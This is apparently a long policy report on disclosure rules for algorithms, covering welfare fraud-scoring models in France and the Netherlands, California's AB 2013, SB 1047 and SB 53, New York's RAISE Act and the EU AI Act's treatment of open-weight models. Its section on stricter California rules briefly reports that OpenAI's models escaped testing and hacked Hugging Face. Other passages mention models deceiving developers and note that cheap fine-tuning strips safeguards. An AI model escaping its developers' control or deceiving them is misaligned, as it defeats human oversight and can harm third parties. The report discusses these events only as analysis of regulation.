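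The minutes of the agency's ethics committee, in CNAF (2025), describe a model with 17 variables in four groups: the household, its resources, its benefits and changes to its file. In tests between April and July 2025, a larger share of the files selected by the model had overpayments of at least €600 over six months than with the 2018 version, and the average overpayment per file was higher. Both measures concern the money recovered per check, so a model could improve on them and still send inspectors disproportionately to single mothers.

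### What access revealed in Rotterdam

The Dutch case shows what outsiders can learn from a complete model. From 2017, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture helped build. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood, marital status and caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom that investigated the system with the magazine WIRED.

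The website *rotterdam risk scores* describes the model as gradient-boosted decision trees, written in the programming language R. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a number. The program builds the trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors, and adds up their results. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees.

An invented example shows why this is harder to follow than a regression. One tree might check whether a person speaks Dutch well and, only if not, whether they have children, adding 0.02 for a parent and subtracting 0.01 for someone without children. In that tree, having children would count against a person with poor Dutch but make no difference to a fluent speaker. Another tree might treat children differently. The city could not publish a single weight for "has children", so an outsider would need the trained model, not just the code used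 to train it, to find out how having children affects the score. A disclosure law that refers only to "source code" could fail to cover the trained model.

The reporters obtained the code, the trained model and its training data under freedom-of-information law. They rebuilt the system, ran it and compared how it scored different groups. They found that it was inaccurate and discriminated by gender and ethnicity, according to the WIRED story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. Women and people with weaker Dutch tended to get higher scores, and language skill can act as a proxy for ethnicity even in a model with no ethnic category. Nobody could have established this from a general description of the system. The city could have tested for it, but told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

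Rotterdam paused the model in 2021, before the public disclosure, because government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of the data risked biased results, according to another Rainforest Journalism Fund page. The reporters later used their access to show in much more detail what was wrong with the model.

The reporters also got that access partly by luck. Rotterdam officials sent them key information by accident, and most municipalities disclose less, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). This is a strong argument for a standing duty to disclose, because without one the public learns most about the cities that cooperate, which may not be the ones with the worst models.

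### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its Smart Check model used 15 data points to decide which new applications for social assistance needed a closer look by an employee. The city described the model in a public register and listed the results of its bias analysis among the pilot's advantages. It chose an explainable model, in which a reader can inspect the separate contribution of each data point. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that the city brought in academics and consultants and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

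Early tests found that the model was biased against applicants with a migrant background. The city corrected this by changing how much different cases counted in training, and then tried the model on live applications. The city dropped the model after it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others in this trial and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

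Amsterdam's outcome shows that bias tests before release can mislead. A correction that works on past files may not work on next month's applicants, and reducing the gap for one group can create one for another. Canada's questionnaire gives credit for precautions such as bias testing, so Amsterdam would presumably have scored well. The city discovered the problem through a live pilot, and it had agreed to judge the model by the pilot's results.

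Openness helped outsiders check the city's account. In response to a records request, Amsterdam disclosed several versions of Smart Check and data on how the model had assessed real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The disclosure made the case against using the model much easier to verify, although it could not make the model fair. Other cities can also now learn from a failure that most governments would have kept to themselves.

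### Could claimants game a published model?

The main argument for secrecy is that people who know how a fraud model works will change their answers to avoid a check. This works only if a claimant can easily change a fact that affects the score without triggering another check, so the argument is much stronger for some inputs than for others.

Most of the Rotterdam inputs that reporters named fail this test. People can't change their age to lower a score, and few would move house or divorce to do so. Caseworkers, not claimants, write the assessments. Income is easier to misstate, but a claimant who hides income to lower a score is committing the fraud the agency is looking for, and the agency can check the figure against tax and payroll records. France has begun to fill in claimants' income declarations for them, which leaves less room to misstate income. A year later, claimants were confirming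 96% of these declarations without asking for a change, according to CNAF (2026).

The agency's detailed presentation, CNAF (2026), says that the score is meant to find the files most likely to contain large overpayments. Many of these come from honest mistakes, which claimants don't try to hide because they don't know they have made them. A published model would be more useful to organised fraudsters, who could invent households and adjust their details until the score is low. They might learn something similar without the code by submitting many false claims and seeing which ones officials check, but publication would spare them that work.

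Variables based on behaviour raise a more serious problem. If frequent changes to a file increase the score, even an honest claimant who knows this may delay reporting a new job or a partner moving in. The delay would cause the kind of overpayment that the model is supposed to prevent. An agency could keep the variable secret, but it would still be penalising people for reporting changes as the law requires. Removing the variable would be better, even if the model became slightly less accurate.

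Random checks are another answer, because nobody can avoid them by studying a formula. They also show how common overpayments are among people whom the model would never select. A working group of CNAF's ethics committee noted in November 2025 that the Council of Europe had been urging governments since 2017 to give up targeting models, which would mean choosing at random or justifying targeting very rigorously. According to the minutes (CNAF, 2025), the agency will find it hard to avoid this debate. However, random checks find fewer overpayments per visit and put more blameless people through an inspection.

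An agency that still fears gaming can give auditors the current model in confidence and publish it once a successor replaces it. This protects the model while it is in use, but claimants must rely on the auditors for several years. CNAF's decision to publish its current code suggests that it considers the risk of gaming manageable, at least for the new version. Publication also makes that risk testable, because if claimants are learning to evade the model, the share of selected files with overpayments of at least €600 should fall faster than it did under the secret version.

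## California: one disclosure law for almost every generative model, another for the largest

Two California laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 apply regardless of what a model is used for, unlike the rules on welfare models, which depend on the decision a model informs. AB 2013 requires almost anyone who offers Californians generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) to publish a summary of the training data. SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it adds duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law covers the points table for bail or the French regression model, which generate no content and took almost no compute to build.

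Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill on powerful models. SB 53 is its milder successor.

### Twelve topics on training data

Under AB 2013, developers must post the summary on their own websites before they make a system, or a substantial update to one, available to the public in California. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the twelve topics it must cover:

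- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- how many data points there are
- what types of data they are
- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
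- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
- when the developer collected them, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates

A developer can give the number of data points as a range, or estimate it for datasets that keep changing. Developers don't have to publish the data, the code or the weights, so an open-weight model with a complete summary could still fail the Open Source Initiative's test.

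The law has no threshold for compute or company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It covers free as well as paid releases, going back to the start of 2022. Its narrow exemptions are for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems for operating aircraft in the national airspace, and military or national-security systems available only to a federal body. The statute also doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as part of the public, so a hospital that builds a model only for its own doctors doesn't have to publish anything. The law therefore leaves out some critical-use models that patients might want to know about.

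Downstream developers also have duties, because fine-tuning counts as a substantial update if it materially changes a system's function or performance. If a university group fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 court transcripts and posts the result for free, the group must describe the transcripts. It is less clear whether the group must also describe the original model's training data. The statute refers to data "used by the developer", which suggests not, but it also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's development. The narrower reading is more sensible, since the group can't describe data that the original developer has kept secret.

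A group that kept decent records could probably write its AB 2013 summary in a day. California also considered a much more demanding data rule, AB 412, which would have required developers to help copyright owners find out whether a model had trained on their works. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2025) argued in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* that the bill threatened small developers. The legislature postponed the bill in 2025. The objection is convincing against a duty to trace individual works, because a small group can't establish who owns millions of web pages. It is much weaker against AB 2013, which requires only a description of the training data.

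### What the summaries reveal

The summaries published so far are very general. OpenAI covers all its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on her drawings would learn little from this. According to Popular AI, a summary may give her a dataset and a collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. A company-wide summary also does little to help someone choose between two models from the same company. The EU requires a comparable summary and provides a template, while California lets each developer choose the format.

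AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and California's Justice Department has requested money for the work. A large company could easily afford a few such penalties. A Chinese developer whose weights Californians download has the same legal duty, but the state would struggle to collect penalties from a company with no assets in the United States.

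### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit are enough. Courts are more lenient still when a law makes a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, as on a food label.

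District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. On the early record, he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply with the law while the appeal is pending. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so a win for xAI would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

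California defends the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias or limitations. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state also relies on "an important governmental interest" in transparency. California's argument is good for some of the topics the summaries cover. Users have an obvious interest in whether a system was trained on personal information, but little in when the developer first used a dataset.

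xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. In its view, even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. It is hard for either side to have everything it wants here. If a page as general as OpenAI's satisfies the law, rivals learn almost nothing from it, but neither do consumers. If the law requires enough detail to be really useful, xAI's complaint about trade secrets becomes much stronger. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer at the hearing where its power to demand information would end.

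Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 suggest where the limit on required disclosures might lie. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to requiring online businesses to assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. Both laws made companies give opinions on contested subjects. AB 2013 is easier to defend because it mostly requires facts. SB 53 could be more vulnerable because it makes the largest developers publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. These cases are about compelled speech, and whether publishing weights is itself protected speech is a separate question.

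### SB 1047 and the objections of open-model developers

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

The cost test would have narrowed the bill over time. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour:

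10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million

The bill would have covered this model. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same training run would cost about $69 million and the bill would not cover the model, even though the model would be just as capable.

Under SB 1047, the developer of a covered model had to write a safety protocol and, before training began, be able to shut the model down promptly. LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, which compares drafts of the bill, also records yearly audits and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer could decide for itself that the risk was acceptable and go ahead without a license, but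 the state's attorney general could sue if the developer had broken its duties.

Open-model developers objected most to the shutdown duty, which they could not carry out on downloaded copies. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone might later shut it down. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the duty applied only to models the developer still controlled. The amendment removed an impossible demand, but it also left published weights outside the shutdown requirement.

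Another objection was that small companies might become liable for adapting an open model. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning addressed this. In August 2024, Wiener also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

Even after the amendments, a copy fine-tuned below the threshold remained a derivative of the original model, and the company that published the weights had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. If a stranger spent $1,000 removing the safeguards from a published model and then used it in an attack, a court might ask whether the original developer should have foreseen this. The answer would often have been yes, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. The bill could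 therefore have stopped some open releases without mentioning open weights. Supporters could reasonably reply that a developer who can foresee a catastrophe shouldn't publish the weights.

### The veto

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that a law aimed only at size could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for setting strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system.

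These complaints rest on different meanings of "high-risk". The one about small models concerns what a model can do. It is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but it would support a broader bill more than no bill. The complaint about settings concerns how a model is used, and it was largely irrelevant to SB 1047's purpose of preventing catastrophes. California has since addressed some sensitive uses separately, for example through privacy regulations on automated decision-making.

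### The expert report's advice on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts including Li for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report argues for transparency partly by pointing to tobacco companies, which hid internal evidence that smoking was harmful and so delayed regulation for decades. AI developers likewise know far more about their models than outsiders do, so the report recommends public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents. These measures would also produce the evidence legislators need before deciding on stricter rules.

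The report advises policymakers to decide what a rule is for before deciding whom it should cover. It considers thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's abilities and its effects, such as how many people use it. Training compute is the most attractive measure of cost, but the report recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also recommends that policymakers have a way to replace a measure, because adjusting a threshold doesn't help if the measure no longer tracks the risk.

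This reasoning supports a wide scope for AB 2013's summaries and a narrow one for assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm FBM, industry commenters on the report asked for clear standards and warned against discouraging open-source development.

### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly called the bill a "light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for safety plans. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. That draft defined such risk as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law keeps the damage figure but lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The harm must come from a single incident involving, for example, help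 with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The law defines a frontier model by compute alone, with no cost test, so it will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Its duties depend on revenue:

| Duty | Frontier developers with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, including intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
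| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |

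According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the framework covers the company's governance, its use of recognised standards, and its procedures for finding and reducing major risks. It must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. Large developers send their summaries on internal use to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own published framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

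SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and the words "modification" and "copying" clearly cover publishing weights. So a developer must publish its report whether it releases a frontier model as a download or through an app. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so a developer can let outside testers examine it first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, without having to publish the report.

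SB 53 also puts very little burden on developers of open-weight models, but it gives the public no extra protection against a release that can't be undone. The developer may publish its report on the day of release, when it is too late to act on a worrying result. It doesn't have to test the model by fine-tuning it for harm first, and nobody can block the release. Incident reporting also works less well for open-weight models, because their developers will often learn of incidents from the news.

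SB 53 is unlikely to cover downstream developers. Although the law counts fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person has used or intends to use. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's 10²⁶-FLOP model is therefore not covered.

The threshold also leaves out some very influential open models. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

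6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek would have had to describe R1's training data under AB 2013, but SB 53 would not have required it to disclose anything about the model's dangers. A smaller open-weight model from a company as large as OpenAI would also be exempt from SB 53's reporting duties, because they apply to frontier models and not to everything a frontier developer releases.

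Newsom had complained that SB 1047 applied only to large models, regardless of how people used them. SB 53 does too, with the same 10²⁶ threshold, but it has no shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases or compulsory audits. This suggests that SB 1047's burden mattered more to Newsom than its scope. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the legislature had traded away provisions on safety and liability.

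### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models trained by distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That could have included some models trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the removal of the release ban. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts New York and Illinois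 among the states that have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53.

### California's turn towards stricter rules

SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for later laws, and events in 2026 provided plenty of it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted a stricter version after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. Such an intrusion might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm generally has to be catastrophic. However, a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk.

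In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for anyone who audits AI, but neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Moses also argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information. If so, requiring developers to publish those reports will not be enough unless someone checks them.

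The experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that the state might assign auditors to companies rather than let them choose their own.

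This is much stronger than SB 53, and its effect on open releases depends heavily on details the legislature must settle. Applying the baseline standards to "all AI companies" would make them a general rule, which could work for simple duties. Independent testing could not cover every model, so the legislature would need to set a threshold for it.

None of the main recommendations listed by the governor's office deals with open weights, but the shutdown requirement raises the same problem as SB 1047. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. If this covers every copy, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of such a model. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, a developer that had published its weights could comply by switching off its own service while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The legislature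 could avoid both results by treating publication as a separate step that requires testing the altered model first.

On 2 December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom planned an order to help agencies carry out new AI regulations faster once they pass. On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, says in the commentary *RTFB* that it would place evaluators inside companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would then count as a frontier model, but one trained with as little as DeepSeek's R1 still would not.

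## The EU AI Act: light duties for open models, heavier ones for the largest

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Unlike California's two laws, it covers both meanings of "high-risk". It sets duties for AI systems based on their use, and for general-purpose AI models based mainly on the compute used to train them. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks benefit claims, and a model is the component that produces its output. Open-source developers have lighter duties in both parts of the Act, except for the riskiest uses and the most powerful models.

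### Open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, are intended for practices that the Act prohibits, or fall under the transparency duties of Article 50.

"High-risk" here refers to how a model is used. If Amsterdam had published Smart Check under an open licence, the exemption would probably not have helped the city, because the model screened applications for social assistance. This is sensible, since making a model publicly available does not help an applicant it wrongly flags.

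The prohibited practices include some kinds of social scoring. Since 2 December 2026 they also include generating sexually explicit material of people without their consent, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and requires developers of generative systems to label the output with a mark that other software can detect. An open-source image generator must therefore add such a mark, but anyone who runs it on their own computer can remove that step.

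Article 2(12) gives open-source developers little advantage, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on systems outside the three exceptions. The developer of a proprietary spam filter, for example, has almost as few duties as the developer of an open-source one.

### General-purpose models

The exemption for models matters more. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Its "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out how the Commission, the EU's executive, will enforce the Act. They treat uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market. The developer, not the repository, is then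 the provider, even if the download is free and the developer is in China. This applies only if the model is supplied as part of a commercial activity, so someone who shares a model purely as a hobby may have no duties.

Article 53 sets out the first four duties in this table, and Article 54 the fifth. The last row applies only to models with systemic risk, which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

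| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other general-purpose model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
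| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft | No | No | Yes |

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and innovation, and publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already makes it transparent. The second reason is only partly right, because an outsider with the weights can test the model but cannot see which tests the developer ran before release or the results. The technical documentation would contain these, along with details of the training process and, according to the Commission, energy consumption.

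The Commission accepts a similar argument about training data. Publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what it was trained on or how the developer dealt with copyright, so open-source developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The policy must include ways to identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining.

The exemption from appointing a representative may cause the most trouble in practice. It applies to developers whose models any European can download, and a foreign company with no office or representative in the EU is hard for regulators to question and even harder to fine.

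### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone obtain the model, use it, modify it and pass it on without payment. A licence fails if it allows only non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses or for companies with very many users. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, so Llama 3 doesn't qualify, although the public can download it.

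A developer may require credit, require modified versions to carry similar terms, and verify users for safety reasons, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The guidelines also accept proportionate bans on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph, which allows no restrictions on use except those on attribution and redistribution. A developer whose licence forbids weapons research can cite the paragraph accepting such bans, which is more specific, but only the EU's Court of Justice can resolve the conflict.

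A model can meet these conditions without being open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, because its developer can keep the training code secret and publish only a summary of the data.

Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model indirectly. The Commission considers a model monetised if users must buy support, if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if it is available only on the developer's own website, with paid access or advertisements. Requiring personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data solely to keep the model secure. Optional paid services don't count, so a company that publishes weights for free download and also sells access through its own interface should keep the exemption. Many open-weight developers earn money this way.

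### The two compute thresholds

The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with one billion parameters typically reaches this figure when trained on a large amount of data. The Commission had proposed a different figure, but changed it after deciding that its example models below 10²³ FLOP were unrepresentative. Academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained those models purely for research.

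The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model could be general-purpose below the threshold.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Developers may learn this before training starts, because they plan large training runs in advance. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is particularly important for planned open-source releases, since compliance may be harder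 after publication.

### Three models classified

The formula from the first section, C = 6ND, gives the training compute of three models of increasing size:

- 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP
- 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

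| Model | Likely class | Duties with a qualifying open licence | Duties otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Not general-purpose | None under Articles 53 to 55 | None under Articles 53 to 55 |
| 70 billion | General-purpose | Copyright policy and training summary | Those two, both sets of documentation and, for a foreign developer, a representative |
| 405 billion | General-purpose with systemic risk | All duties | All duties |

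The smallest model is close to the threshold of 10²³ FLOP and would cross it with 2.4 trillion training tokens instead of 2 trillion. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and with an error that large, the true figure could be as high as 1.09 × 10²³. Its developer would be wise to write the training summary anyway.

The middle group contains some very capable models. DeepSeek's R1 has a permissive licence and was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer needs only the copyright policy and the summary. The developer of the largest example, which has the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B, would have every duty even if it adopted a qualifying licence. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, so neither DeepSeek nor Meta has to comply yet for these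 models.

### When a downstream developer becomes responsible

A downstream developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, in the Commission's view, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. A university group that fine-tunes it on 20,000 court transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would use:

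6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁸) = 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is 1/25,000 of the threshold. The group would have no duties under Article 53, but California's AB 2013 would require it to describe the transcripts. Even above the threshold, a downstream developer has to document only the modification and its data, unless the original model has systemic risk.

If the group cannot find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed figure applies. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The group would reach it after about 80 billion tokens. An open-source developer that keeps its token count secret can therefore make the test 63 times stricter for people who build on this model. This would affect few of them, since most fine-tuning uses far fewer than 80 billion tokens.

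The test is a good guide to how much new documentation a modification needs but a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because removing safeguards takes very little compute. The Commission justifies the threshold for systemic-risk models by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The company that publishes a systemic-risk model's weights, the only party that can still decide to withhold them, therefore has the duty to test what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

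### How well compute tracks capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute works fairly well as a proxy among models of one generation. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compiles scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 66.8% and 79.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.5%. Meta trained all three on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the larger models, which scored higher, also took more compute to train.

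Across developers and years, the relationship between training compute and score is much looser. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, scored 87.2% with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023 trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, but scored only 70.6%. Falcon's developer reported that score, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of almost 17 points is too large for test conditions alone to explain.

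Distillation weakens the connection further. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 405-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and brings the total to 2.6 × 10²⁴. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model doesn't count, although the smaller model inherits some of its abilities. If the developer generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, the compute used to generate the discarded text would also count, and the total would rise to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the systemic-risk threshold.

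The Act provides two ways to correct the classification. One is for a developer above the threshold to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. A new model with the abilities of Llama 3.1 405B would have a good case in late 2026, because it would be compared with the best models of the day. But the developer must prove its claim, cannot use its safeguards as an argument, and must comply with all the duties until the Commission agrees.

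The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. This is much less useful for open weights, because the developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded the model. A compute threshold applies before release. For open models that are capable despite using less compute, the better remedy would be a short capability test before publication, with the Commission basing its designation on the result.

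### The Code of Practice and weights that nobody can monitor

A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Mistral signed but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

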